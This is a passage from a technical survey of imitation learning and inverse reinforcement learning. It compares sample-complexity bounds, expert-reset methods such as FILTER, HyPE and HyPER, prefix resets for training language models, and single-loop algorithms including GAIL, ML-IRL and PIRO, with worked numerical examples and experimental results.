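The number of demonstrations needed for a longer task depends on the expert and the policy class. The following results are for cloning with the logarithmic loss, when each step can earn a reward of up to 1 and the expert's policy is in the class. They leave out constants and some logarithmic factors. c is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. If each time step has a separate policy, c is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class for one time step.

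| Expert | Policy class | Bound on the loss | Demonstrations needed if T doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared parameters for all steps | Tc/n | Twice as many |
| Deterministic | Separate policy for each step | T²c/n | Four times as many |
| Randomises | Shared parameters | T√(c/n) | Four times as many |
| Randomises, and no single action changes the later return by more than a constant | Shared parameters | √(Tc/n) + Tc/n | Twice as many |

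The quadratic claim still holds in the second and third rows. With separate policies, the learner must learn T policies instead of one. An expert that randomises is harder to copy because a few demonstrations may not show how often it takes each action. Foster and colleagues prove that the growth rate in the third row cannot be improved in general, even if the learner can query the expert. The linear growth in the first row is also unavoidable in general, even if the learner knows the environment's dynamics, can query the expert and can easily correct its mistakes.

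Querying the expert can help with separate policies. In DAgger, the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reaches. If no wrong action lowers the total reward by more than μ when the expert takes over afterwards, a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss reduces T²c/n to about μTc/n. An IRL learner usually has no expert to query.

Foster and colleagues also tested cloning with rewards scaled to keep R roughly constant. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute that increase to the more complex policy that longer strings require.

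The argument about disagreements is less useful for continuous actions. A learner that predicts a steering angle of 10.01 degrees instead of 10 has disagreed with the expert, so almost every episode contains a disagreement, and the size of the errors matters. If the system is unstable and an error of 0.001 doubles at each step, it exceeds 1 after ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon in such systems, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that fitting the expert's actions only guarantees a match near the expert's trajectories, so the learner has to keep its errors small at every step to stay where the guarantee applies. The walking task in Foster and colleagues'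 experiments also had continuous actions, so exponential growth is not inevitable.

### Later work on the limits of the policy class

When the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, the error of cloning can again grow with the horizon T. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss can choose a policy whose error is about T times that of the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data. Error here is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories. If the best policy has an error of 0.001 and T is 100, cloning may choose one with an error of about 0.1. The corresponding factor for return is √T when total reward is at most 1.

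Rohatgi and colleagues also give an offline algorithm that reduces the factor of T to a constant. Like STILE, it is impractical, because it must solve a difficult game over whole trajectories. They prove that methods that fit the policy one time step at a time cannot avoid the factor of T in general, although the best policy's error in their example is only 2^(−T). They also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better for one simple family of sequence models, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

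These results qualify Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' statement that all offline algorithms suffer from compounding errors when the expert is outside the class. The demonstrations can be enough to avoid these errors if the best available policy produces nearly the same trajectories as the expert, but finding a good policy may take too much computation.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, accept that interactive methods lose their horizon advantage when the learner can represent the expert's policy, but they find a different advantage when it cannot. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert in states the learner reaches and, like FAIL, works forwards one time step at a time. It needs a function class that contains the expert's value function, defined here for each state-action pair. This function can be much simpler than the policy, for example when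 the expert chooses among equally good actions in a complicated way.

Viano and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone cannot provide this advantage. Even with two candidate value functions and two time steps, an offline learner may need demonstrations in proportion to the number of states. However, OVI does not improve the dependence on the horizon T. If the reward per step is at most 1, OVI's bound on expert queries grows as T⁹, or T⁵ for a variant.

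They also show that, in another two-step task, a learner that is given the exact reward and can query the expert may still need a number of episodes proportional to the number of states. This is because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. The result is consistent with the bounds for MMDP and the dual methods, which also assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. A class that contained the expert's policy for every version of this task would be so large that those methods would also need a number of interactions that grows with the number of states.

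### What a finite set of demonstrations changes

The bounds in the first table assume that the learner knows the expert's state distribution and its return under every reward. With n demonstrations it can only estimate them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the estimated returns are all within

T√(ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n))

of the true ones. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a similar formula, but they count every state-action pair as a separate sample. Steps in the same trajectory depend on each other, so it is safer to count whole trajectories.

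With T = 100, 1,000 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, this error is at most 23 for 100 demonstrations and 2.3 for 10,000. The learner's loss can be twice as large, even if it solves the game perfectly, because the estimates may understate the expert's performance under the true reward and overstate it under another. More training rounds cannot remove this error, and a larger reward class increases it.

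For a deterministic expert and 1,000 policies, Foster and colleagues' upper bound on the loss from cloning is 85 with 100 demonstrations and 0.85 with 10,000. The corresponding bounds for IRL are 46 and 4.6. IRL has the better guarantee here with few demonstrations, but cloning has the better one with many because its bound falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, while IRL's falls as 1/√n. For linear rewards, however, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a rate for IRL comparable to cloning's.

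Demonstrations can also miss states. Suppose one drive in a hundred starts on an icy road. A set of 100 demonstrations then has a 37% chance of including no such drive, in which case a learner with expert resets would never practise on ice. Conventional search would sometimes start on ice, but its reward would have to generalise from dry roads.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues account for missed states by adding an error proportional to ε_Π, which shrinks as the number of demonstrated state-action pairs grows. But their proof wrongly assumes that if the average possible gain over the demonstrated states is small, the gain is small in each of those states. In CLIFF, correcting the slip gains 10 in the first state and nothing in the other 99, so the average is 0.1. Without this assumption, the proof must allow for a gain of up to T in a single state, and the resulting error bound can grow as T².

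Interacting with the environment can reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs, even if it cannot query the expert. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) describes an algorithm, Mimic-MD, that reduces this number by a factor of √T, or 10 for a 100-step task. A later method, MB-TAIL, achieves the best possible rate when demonstrations are plentiful, without knowing the environment's dynamics in advance.

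In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) prove horizon-free guarantees for a method that learns a model of the environment. The guarantees cover both the number of demonstrations and the amount of interaction, and they improve when the policy's variance is lower.

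## How much interaction does each approach need, and what do experiments show?

In the worst case, a learner that always starts at the beginning of the task needs exponentially more interaction than one that can start from the expert's states. Swamy and colleagues prove this for conventional IRL by adapting a tree construction by Sham Kakade.

### The exponential lower bound

At every node of the tree, each of the |A| actions leads to a different branch, so an episode of T steps ends at one of |A|^T leaves. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward gives 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, and the true reward gives 1 at the expert's leaf. On this tree, conventional IRL needs on the order of |A|^T interactions to bring its loss below half the best possible return.

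Conventional IRL uses the demonstrations to choose a reward but ignores them when it searches for a policy. Each practice episode starts at the root and earns nothing unless it ends at a rewarded leaf. An episode that earns nothing rules out only the leaf it reached. With two actions and 100 steps, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 leaves. At a billion episodes per second, visiting them all would take about 40 trillion years.

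The argument covers both dual and primal methods because both solve a full reinforcement learning problem from the root. A dual method has to find the one leaf that the current reward favours. A primal method searches under the average of all past rewards, so several leaves may carry some reward. If the reward player has picked one leaf twice and another once, the first is worth 2/3 and the second 1/3. The method therefore cannot stop at the first rewarded leaf it finds, because another may be worth more. Ren and colleagues add that small policy steps, as in GAIL, do not avoid the problem. Even if the reward player always chose the true reward, the small steps would still eventually have to reach the optimal policy.

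The bound depends on the sparse rewards. If the reward player could give partial credit at every node on the expert's path, an ordinary search would find each correct turn after a few tries. The bound also applies only to particular imitation algorithms, since cloning solves the tree with one demonstration. Sun and colleagues prove a similar separation when the demonstration does not show the expert's actions. In their family of two-action tasks, no reinforcement learning algorithm can reliably get within ε of the optimum in fewer than about 2^T/ε² episodes. An imitation algorithm with one demonstration needs only on the order of T episodes, because it can try the actions at each step and keep the one that leads to the expert's next state.

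Expert resets make the same tree easy to search. PSDP starts one step above the expert's leaf, where one of the two actions earns the reward. It freezes that action, moves one step back and tries both actions again. Over 100 steps, this takes 200 practice runs and about 10,000 steps of interaction. The reward can stay at the expert's leaf throughout, so an outer-loop method needs no more interaction than a method that chooses the reward at each stage.

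### Counting the interactions

For less tidy tasks, Swamy and colleagues bound the interaction MMDP needs. To bring the error of one stage down to ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most on the order of

log(|Π||F|/δ) · T³|A|²/ε²

steps in the environment. The stage game has one payoff for each pair of a policy and a reward, so MMDP has to estimate |Π||F| averages from the same recordings. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, this takes about log(|Π||F|/δ) · R²/ε² recordings, where R is the range of the values being averaged. A recording can earn up to T in total, and reweighting the random first action can multiply this by |A|, so R is about T|A|. Each recording lasts up to T steps, which gives the third factor of T.

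The count is higher than necessary because the proof omits the stage objective's division by T when setting the range R. With the division, R would be about |A| and the bound would shrink by a factor of T².

The following figures use T = 100, two actions and ε = 0.001, so the ε̄T² bound on the loss is 10. They omit constants and, for MMDP, the logarithm, which is about 17 with 1,000 policies, 1,000 rewards and δ = 0.05.

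| Method | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|
| Conventional search on the tree | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| MMDP, one stage | 4 × 10^12 |
| MMDP, all 100 stages | 4 × 10^14 |
| Dual MMDP, 690 reward revisions | 2.8 × 10^17 |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because a loss of at most 10 guarantees nothing on the tree, where the best return is 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.5 there, MMDP needs ε = 0.00005. The tree also has 2^100 policies and 2^100 rewards, which raises the logarithm to about 142. MMDP then needs about 2 × 10^19 steps, which is still more than 50 billion times fewer than 2^100.

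With the same formula and target of 0.5, MMDP's bound is larger than 2^T when the episode length T is below about 58. The bound is a poor guide to how much interaction an algorithm uses in practice, since PSDP needed only 200 runs on the tree. It is mainly useful for showing that the required interaction grows as a power of T.

### The price of revising the reward outside

Primal MMDP solves T stage problems once. Its dual solves all T again after every revision of the reward, so the interaction it needs grows in proportion to the number of revisions. For Dual NRMM, interaction grows with both the number of revisions and the number of policy updates within each one.

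The dual cannot simply reuse its old recordings when the reward changes. Each recording shows what happens when the learner takes an action and then follows the frozen policies, and a new reward leads to new frozen policies. Only the recordings for the last time step remain valid. Primal MMDP avoids this problem because it never changes the later policies once it has frozen them.

The 690 revisions come from the reward term in GUITAR's bound, T√(ln|F|/N). With 1,000 rewards, N must be about 690 for this term to fall to 10. The policy error adds another 10, so the dual's total bound is 20. When the reward is known, each stage has to estimate only |Π| averages, which reduces the logarithm from about 17 to 10, but this reduction is small compared with a factor of 690.

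These are worst-case counts, and the dual may need far fewer revisions. On the tree, a reward player that looks for the largest shortfall first picks the reward at the expert's leaf, because the expert earns nothing under any other reward. One sweep of PSDP then finds the expert's policy, so the dual needs no more interaction than the primal.

### FILTER

In FILTER, Swamy and colleagues' variant of NRMM, a practice run starts from an expert state with probability α and from the beginning otherwise. Setting α = 1 gives NRMM, and α = 0 gives the conventional baseline, which they call moment matching (MM). A designer can keep α fixed, or lower it during training so that the learner first finds a reasonable policy from the expert's states and then practises the whole task.

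FILTER's bound is the smaller of ε̄T² and ε̄_RL T, where ε̄_RL is the average worst-case shortfall per step from the true start. With T = 100, ε̄ = 0.001 and ε̄_RL = 0.05, the two terms are 10 and 5, so at least one policy from the run loses at most 5.

The experiments used five simulated tasks. Three were locomotion tasks in the PyBullet physics simulator (Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah), with 25 demonstrations from an expert trained by reinforcement learning. Cloning already matches the expert under these conditions, so Swamy and colleagues made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one. The demonstrations did not contain this noise. In the other two tasks, which had no added noise, a four-legged "ant" had to cross a large maze.

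Over 10 runs per method, FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than MM, a much improved version of GAIL, on four of the five tasks. It also outperformed cloning on four. Swamy and colleagues show these results as learning curves and give no final scores or exact figure for the speed-up.

The curves count only the interaction used to improve the policy. After every 5,000 of these steps, the learner also played four full episodes to update the reward, which could add up to 4,000 steps because each episode could last up to 1,000. MM also played these extra episodes, so the comparison between the two is fair.

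The best α depended on the task. On the locomotion tasks, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, perhaps because the learner had to accelerate from a standstill before it could match the expert's gait. In the mazes, where exploration is harder, α = 1 worked better. Gradually lowering α worked no better than a fixed 0.5 in the experiments that included both.

Resets alone do not explain the maze results. FILTER also began with 10,000 steps of behavioral cloning and drew half of its training batches from the demonstrations. When Ren and colleagues later ran FILTER on the large mazes without mixing in demonstrations, it earned no reward.

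Swamy and colleagues did not run MMDP on these long tasks. They compared FILTER's two rules for choosing the reward, a best response and a no-regret rule. The two performed about equally well. Both versions revise the reward on the same schedule, so the experiments do not compare stage-by-stage with outer-loop reward selection.

### Training on the expert's data and the learner's own

Ren and colleagues sought a similar reduction in interaction without resets in the real environment. In their first algorithm, HyPE, the learner plays ordinary episodes from the beginning, then fits its estimates of future reward to a mixture of those episodes and the demonstrations. The demonstrations give it examples of good states and actions that it would otherwise have to find by chance. HyPE does not need a model of the environment.

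Their second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from the same mixture. It then trains the policy inside the model, which is a program and so can be started from any expert state. HyPER needs the real environment only to check how the policy behaves and to improve the model.

Both algorithms have guarantees that start from the expert-relative oracle bound. For HyPE, the policy term is of order T²/√M after M updates under each reward. Making it linear in T therefore takes about T² updates, or 10,000 for a 100-step task. This result needs strong assumptions about the environment and about the functions that estimate future reward. HyPER's policy term is

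(ε̄_π + 2√ε̄_M) T²,

where ε̄_π and ε̄_M are the average regrets of the policy and the model. The square root makes the model term demanding. To bring it down to 10 for T = 100, ε̄_M has to fall to 0.00000025.

In practice, the methods need much less interaction than these bounds suggest. Ren and colleagues tested them on Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker, four locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, with 64 demonstrations and random action noise. They gave HyPE and the other model-free methods 1 million steps each, and gave HyPER, which learns a model, 150,000. HyPE and HyPER reached the highest rewards, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. They also beat FILTER, although FILTER's worst-case bound has the same form. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because FILTER uses the expert's states but not its actions. With only five demonstrations, HyPE still learned faster than the other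 model-free IRL methods, but HyPER did poorly, probably because it had too little data to learn an accurate model.

The large mazes separate the effects of mixed data and resets more clearly:

| Method | Mixed data | Expert resets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | No | No | No reward |
| FILTER | No | In the environment | No reward |
| HyPE | Yes | No | Some reward, below cloning |
| HyPE with resets | Yes | In the environment | Above cloning |
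| HyPER | Yes | Inside the learned model | Above cloning |

HyPER matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. In these mazes, resets helped only once the learner also trained on the expert's actions. The methods had the benchmark's entire dataset as demonstrations, and HyPER pretrained its model on part of it, so these results do not show how the methods would perform with only a few demonstrations.

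*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) describes a simpler reset-free method, which adds the expert's transitions to the learner's replay buffer. It also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of an expert state. Together, these changes helped the learner reach the expert's performance faster on MuJoCo tasks.

### Has anyone compared the two approaches directly?

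None of these experiments compares primal MMDP with its dual. In the mazes, HyPER comes close to a backward sweep. Its practice runs start from expert states in a window that covers 5% of the episode and moves from the end to the beginning. The reward changes every 2,000 policy steps while the window moves. But HyPER trains one policy for all time steps and never freezes the policy for later steps, and Ren and colleagues did not test a version that held the reward fixed during the sweep.

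In the experiments described earlier, Sun and colleagues compared FAIL, which solves a separate game for each time step, with GAIL, which learns a single reward for the whole episode. They used 6, 12 or 25 demonstrations, up to a million training samples and ten runs per method. FAIL did better on the 50-step tasks, but it also differed from GAIL in its class of reward functions, its policy optimiser and its use of a separate policy for each step, and any of these could explain the result. A cleaner test would run both versions of MMDP on tasks of about that length, with the same demonstrations and amount of interaction.

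Later work on expert resets is about where the learner should start, not when the reward should change. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared MM, FILTER and GUITAR in a smaller ant maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR, which started its practice runs from states on a route the learner could follow, was the only interactive method to solve this version. Its advantage over FILTER was smaller in a milder version, where a time limit kept the learner out of the second half of the maze. These tests favour GUITAR because its starting states came from the best policy available to the learner, and a designer would not normally have that policy.

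### Where resets are possible

The theory of reinforcement learning distinguishes several kinds of access to an environment. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the main ones:

- With online access, every episode begins at the usual start.
- A local simulator can also return to states the learner has already visited.
- A generative model, or global simulator, can sample the result of any action in any state.
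- With μ-resets, the learner can start from states drawn from a given distribution μ.

Ren and colleagues describe FILTER as needing a generative model, but μ-resets are enough if μ is the distribution of the expert's states, because the learner never has to start anywhere else.

Many simulators can load a saved state, so demonstrations recorded in the same simulator can supply the starting points. A video of the expert may not be enough, because it does not record every speed and force. On a physical robot, someone would have to put the robot and every object back in place, and no one can place a running robot in mid-stride at the right speed.

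Even a simulator cannot always put the learner in the expert's states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues changed the simulated robot's limb lengths and joint ranges so that the learner's body differed from the expert's. The expert's states were impossible for the learner's body, so FILTER could not run. GUITAR could, because it started from states recorded with a body like the learner's, and it learned faster than MM.

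Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER where resets are available, partly because it can use demonstrations that do not record actions. They recommend HyPER where the learner can build a good model, as a household robot might if it does many tasks in the same kitchen. HyPE suits cases where neither resets nor a good model is possible.

Text generation is the easiest case. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the state is the text so far. Generation can therefore start from any prefix of a demonstration, so a 500-token answer has 500 starting points, counting the empty prefix. The structure is also the same as in the lower bound, because each token is a branch of a tree and the reward often comes only at the end. A trained language model already favours sensible branches, so its search is more likely to succeed than a random one.

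Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, used such resets to train language models on human preferences. Their method learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of texts and then keeps it fixed. Each practice run starts from a partial text in the dataset, and the model writes the rest. On a summarisation task and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 rated the method's outputs above those of two standard methods, PPO and DPO. The resets added no computation or memory to PPO. The summarisation models also did better on news articles they had not trained on, which suggests that the resets did not make them overfit the dataset.

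By 2026, several groups were using prefixes to teach language models to solve problems they could rarely solve unaided. *POPE* (2026) reports that known solutions can guide exploration on hard problems even when training the model to imitate them is ineffective. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts training runs from prefixes of correct solutions. It proves that, if the model class can produce those solutions, the best policy for the prefixed problems is also best for the original ones. It also proves that prefixes reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of the context length, which is much smaller than the exponential reduction on the tree.

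A model that always trains with a prefix may still struggle to start without one. FILTER addresses this problem by mixing starting points. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts prefix length during training to keep the success rate near a target, since earlier work found that models learn most when about half of their attempts succeed. It then shortens the prefixes until none remain, so the final model works from the beginning.

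Resets take more work when the model also acts on something outside the text, such as a program or a website. The method in *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) replays the first part of a stronger model's successful run in the environment and lets the learner continue from there. One run can supply several starting points. Replaying depends on the environment responding to the actions as it did the first time.

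Most of these language-model methods train on a reward based on whether the answer is correct, while Chang and colleagues' method learns its reward once, before training the policy. Their results are evidence that starting from good states reduces the interaction needed for training, but none of these methods revises the reward to match an expert.

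## What happens if the policy is only partly solved before the reward changes?

The bounds for outer-loop selection assume that the learner finishes a policy search under each reward. In the experiments described above, FILTER and HyPER instead revised the reward on a fixed schedule, whether or not the search had finished. Revising early saves computation, but the learner then compares the expert with a policy that may be far from optimal for the current reward. A proof that covers early revision has to show either that the policy stays close to optimal or that the shortfall does no harm.

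Many papers on this subject use "inner loop" to mean the full policy search. In those papers, a "single-loop" method replaces that search with one or a few policy updates.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted to avoid dual ascent's full policy search for every reward. GAIL's classifier, D(s, a), estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner instead of the expert. Each round has three steps:

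1. Play episodes with the current policy.
2. Take one gradient step that makes the classifier better at telling the learner from the expert.
3. Take one policy step that lowers the expected total of log D.

The policy step uses Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

The earlier two-action task shows why small steps matter. Suppose the expert takes A three quarters of the time and the learner takes each action half the time. A perfectly trained classifier gives A the value 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4 and B the value 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67. With −log D as the reward, A earns 0.92 and B earns 0.41. A learner that solved this problem completely would always take A. The next classifier would give B an unlimited reward, because only the expert takes it, and the learner would switch to B. With small steps, the learner raises the probability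 of A gradually. When it reaches three quarters, D is 0.5 for both actions, so they earn the same reward and the policy stops changing.

At that point both actions earn 0.69, so training a new learner on the final reward would not favor A. Ho and Ermon describe the classifier as a "local cost function", since it only indicates how to improve the current policy.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tests GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. On Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as was used to train the expert from the true reward.

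Later papers proved convergence, at first only for special cases. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that alternating updates reach the optimal solution in linear quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to neural networks, but only very wide ones, and only in a class of environments with a linear structure.

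Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, dropped the linear structure. Their algorithm optimises the reward almost completely before each single policy step. They assume that:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Under every policy, the influence of the starting state fades exponentially fast.
- The objective is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere and so has a single best reward.

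After K policy steps, the error is then at most of order 1/√K, or about 1/K for a version of TRPO with added regularisation.

A penalty on the reward parameters usually supplies the strong concavity, but it also loosens the guarantee, because the bound on the learner's worst-case shortfall is the largest value of the penalty plus the optimisation error. A slight penalty is enough for linear rewards, but a neural network needs one large enough to outweigh the network's own curvature, which can make the bound uninformative. The theorem does not cover the original GAIL, which takes one classifier step per round and trains a neural network without such a penalty.

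### One policy step, then one reward step

Maximum entropy IRL is easier to analyse, because the entropy bonus gives each reward exactly one optimal policy. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write π_θ for the optimal policy under reward parameters θ. They look for the θ that maximises the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

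L(θ) = E[Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t | s_t)],

averaged over the expert's trajectories. The gradient of L is the expert's expected discounted total of ∇r minus that of π_θ, where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to θ. For linear rewards, this is the difference in feature counts that dual ascent uses.

The exact gradient requires π_θ and therefore a full policy search. Zeng and colleagues use the policy they already have:

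1. Hold the reward at θ_k and compute the soft action values Q_k of the current policy π_k.
2. Set π_{k+1}(a | s) proportional to exp Q_k(s, a).
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert and one from π_{k+1}, and subtract their totals of ∇r to estimate the gradient.
4. Move θ by a step of size α along this estimate.

Step 2 improves the policy but does not usually make it optimal, so the gradient estimate in step 3 is biased. To measure the lag, let e_k be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the soft values of the current policy and those of the optimal policy for the current reward. The proof shows that

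e_k ≤ γ e_{k−1} + 2L_q ‖θ_k − θ_{k−1}‖,

where L_q limits how fast the optimal values change with θ. The policy step shrinks the old lag by the discount factor γ, and the reward step adds new lag. If γ is 0.9 and each reward step adds at most 0.01, the lag settles at no more than 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Reward steps a tenth as large would reduce that to 0.01.

Optimisation researchers call this a two-timescale method, because the policy converges quickly towards a target that moves slowly. For a run of K iterations, Zeng and colleagues set α to a constant divided by K^σ, with σ between 0 and 1. The average squared length of the gradient is then at most of order

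K^(−σ) + K^(−(1−σ)) + K^(−1).

A larger σ makes the reward steps smaller. This reduces the first term, which includes the effect of the lag, but increases the second, because the reward changes more slowly. With σ = 1/2, the bound falls as 1/√K, so a hundred times as many iterations reduce it tenfold.

The theorem assumes exact soft values, but the experiments replaced steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With a single demonstration, the method scored 4,984 on the simulated Ant task, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert. On Humanoid, a version whose reward depended only on the state scored slightly above the expert. However, f-IRL, an earlier single-loop method without a convergence proof, often scored almost as well, for example 4,464 on Walker compared with 4,505. The scores are therefore weak evidence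 that the convergence guarantee improves performance.

### What a stationary point promises

The theorem shows that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of L is zero. When the reward is linear, L is concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum, where π_θ has the same expected feature totals as the expert. A nearly zero gradient is also useful in this case, because it means that the feature totals are nearly equal and therefore that the returns are too, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

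For nonlinear rewards, a stationary point only means that no small change in θ improves the fit to first order. An example is the earlier two-action task with an expert that takes A 75% of the time and a learned reward of h for A and −h for B, where h = 2θ(θ − 1)². Starting from θ = 0, gradient ascent with small steps raises θ to 1/3, where h has a local peak of about 0.30, and stops. The learner then takes A 64% of the time. A value of θ near 1.44 would reproduce the expert's 75%, but to reach it, gradient ascent would have to pass through rewards that fit worse. If the true reward is 1 for A and −1 for B, the learner's expected true reward stays 0.21 below the expert's however long it trains.

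*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) also objects that the 2022 theorem does not bound how far the expert is from optimal under the learned reward, and that the algorithm it covers requires exact action values and infinitely long trajectories. The paper's single-loop algorithm estimates everything from samples. It stops each episode with probability 1 − γ at every step, so finite episodes give unbiased estimates of infinite discounted sums.

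They restrict the rewards to weighted sums of features, with weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let G(π, w) be the entropy-regularised return of π minus the expert's. The reward player wants to make G small. With reward steps proportional to 1/√K, two quantities are at most of order 1/√K on average: the policy's lag behind the optimum for the current reward, and the reward player's regret. For the average w̄ of the reward weights, the argument is

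max over π of G(π, w̄) ≤ (1/K) Σ G(π_k, w_k) + lag ≤ ε_real + lag + regret,

where ε_real is how far the expert is from optimal under the best reward in the class. This is the dual proof with a small lag in place of exact best responses.

The expert is within ε + ε_real of optimal under the learned reward after an expected number of environment samples of order 1/ε². Bringing the optimal policy for that reward within ε of the expert's policy in total variation distance takes an expected number of order 1/ε⁴. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first count by 100 and the second by 10,000. In each round, the algorithm estimates the value of every action in every state, so it needs a generative model and is practical only for small problems. A further assumption is that the policies reached during training do not neglect states that the optimal policies visit often.

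### Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization

A method can converge in the long run and still get worse in some rounds. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, wanted an update that never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations. Up to a constant, this likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π_θ, r_θ),

where J is discounted and includes the entropy bonus. Evaluating ℓ at a new θ requires a new policy search. Their substitute, ℓ_old(θ), keeps the old policy π_old in place of π_θ. It has the same value and gradient as ℓ at the old parameters, but it is too optimistic elsewhere because it ignores how the policy would respond.

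The key inequality limits this optimism. If no reward changes by more than Δ, then

ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ℓ_old(θ_new) − CΔ,

C = 2|A|/(1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)|A|R + (γ − γ² + 2)|A| ln|A|]/(1 − γ)⁴,

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. The theoretical method, Trust Region Reward Optimization, maximises the right side of the inequality and then solves for the new policy exactly. The right side equals ℓ(θ_old) when nothing changes, so the likelihood can never fall. Since this version finishes each policy search, it is an outer-loop method.

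With this value of C, however, the likelihood cannot rise either. Changing every reward by at most Δ changes each of the two returns in ℓ_old by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so ℓ_old can rise by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). The penalty CΔ is always larger, so the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged. In the two-action task, with rewards of at most 1 and a single step (γ = 0), C is about 17. Moving θ from 0 to 0.2 raises ℓ_old by 0.1 but adds a penalty of 3.4, even though the true likelihood would rise by 0.08.

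Controlling the step size is still sensible. In the same task, a move from 0 to 2 raises ℓ_old by 1 but lowers the true likelihood by 0.33. For small steps, the optimism grows only with the square of the change, so a quadratic penalty would allow progress.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and makes the updates excessively small. Their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces it with an adjustable coefficient μ:

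1. Improve the policy with k rounds of SAC under the current reward.
2. Take n gradient steps on the reward to raise ℓ_old minus μ times the size of the reward change, measured on sampled states and actions.
3. Increase μ if the reward changed much more than a target amount, and decrease it if the reward changed much less.

With k = n = 1 and μ = 0, PIRO becomes the single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues, listed as ML-IRL in the table below. There is no proof that PIRO improves steadily, because its policy search is partial and its penalty no longer comes from the inequality.

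The experiments covered nine simulated tasks, with one demonstration each except for ten on the pen task. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Task | Expert | PIRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 (ML-IRL) |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 (ML-IRL) |
| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 (ML-IRL) |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,536 (GAIL) |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 (ML-IRL) |
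| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 11.9 (HyPE) |
| Ant in a medium maze | 26.9 | 9.4 | 3.4 (MM and IQ-Learn) |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 (AIRL) |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,062.5 | 254.0 | 44.1 (cloning) |

PIRO led on eight tasks, although it earned only about a third of the expert's reward in the medium maze and a quarter on the pen task. Its learning curves were mostly steadier than the other methods'. An iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about the same as ML-IRL, while GAIL took 3 to 14 seconds.

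The scores of the weaker methods depend heavily on the set-up. On Walker, f-IRL scored 244 here and 4,464 in the 2022 experiments, although both used the same source of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues standardised the batch sizes and training steps across methods, which may have favoured some methods. PIRO's lead over ML-IRL is more informative, since ML-IRL did well in both sets of experiments. PIRO always starts episodes from the beginning, and the paper suggests adding expert resets to make policy search more efficient.

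### Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning

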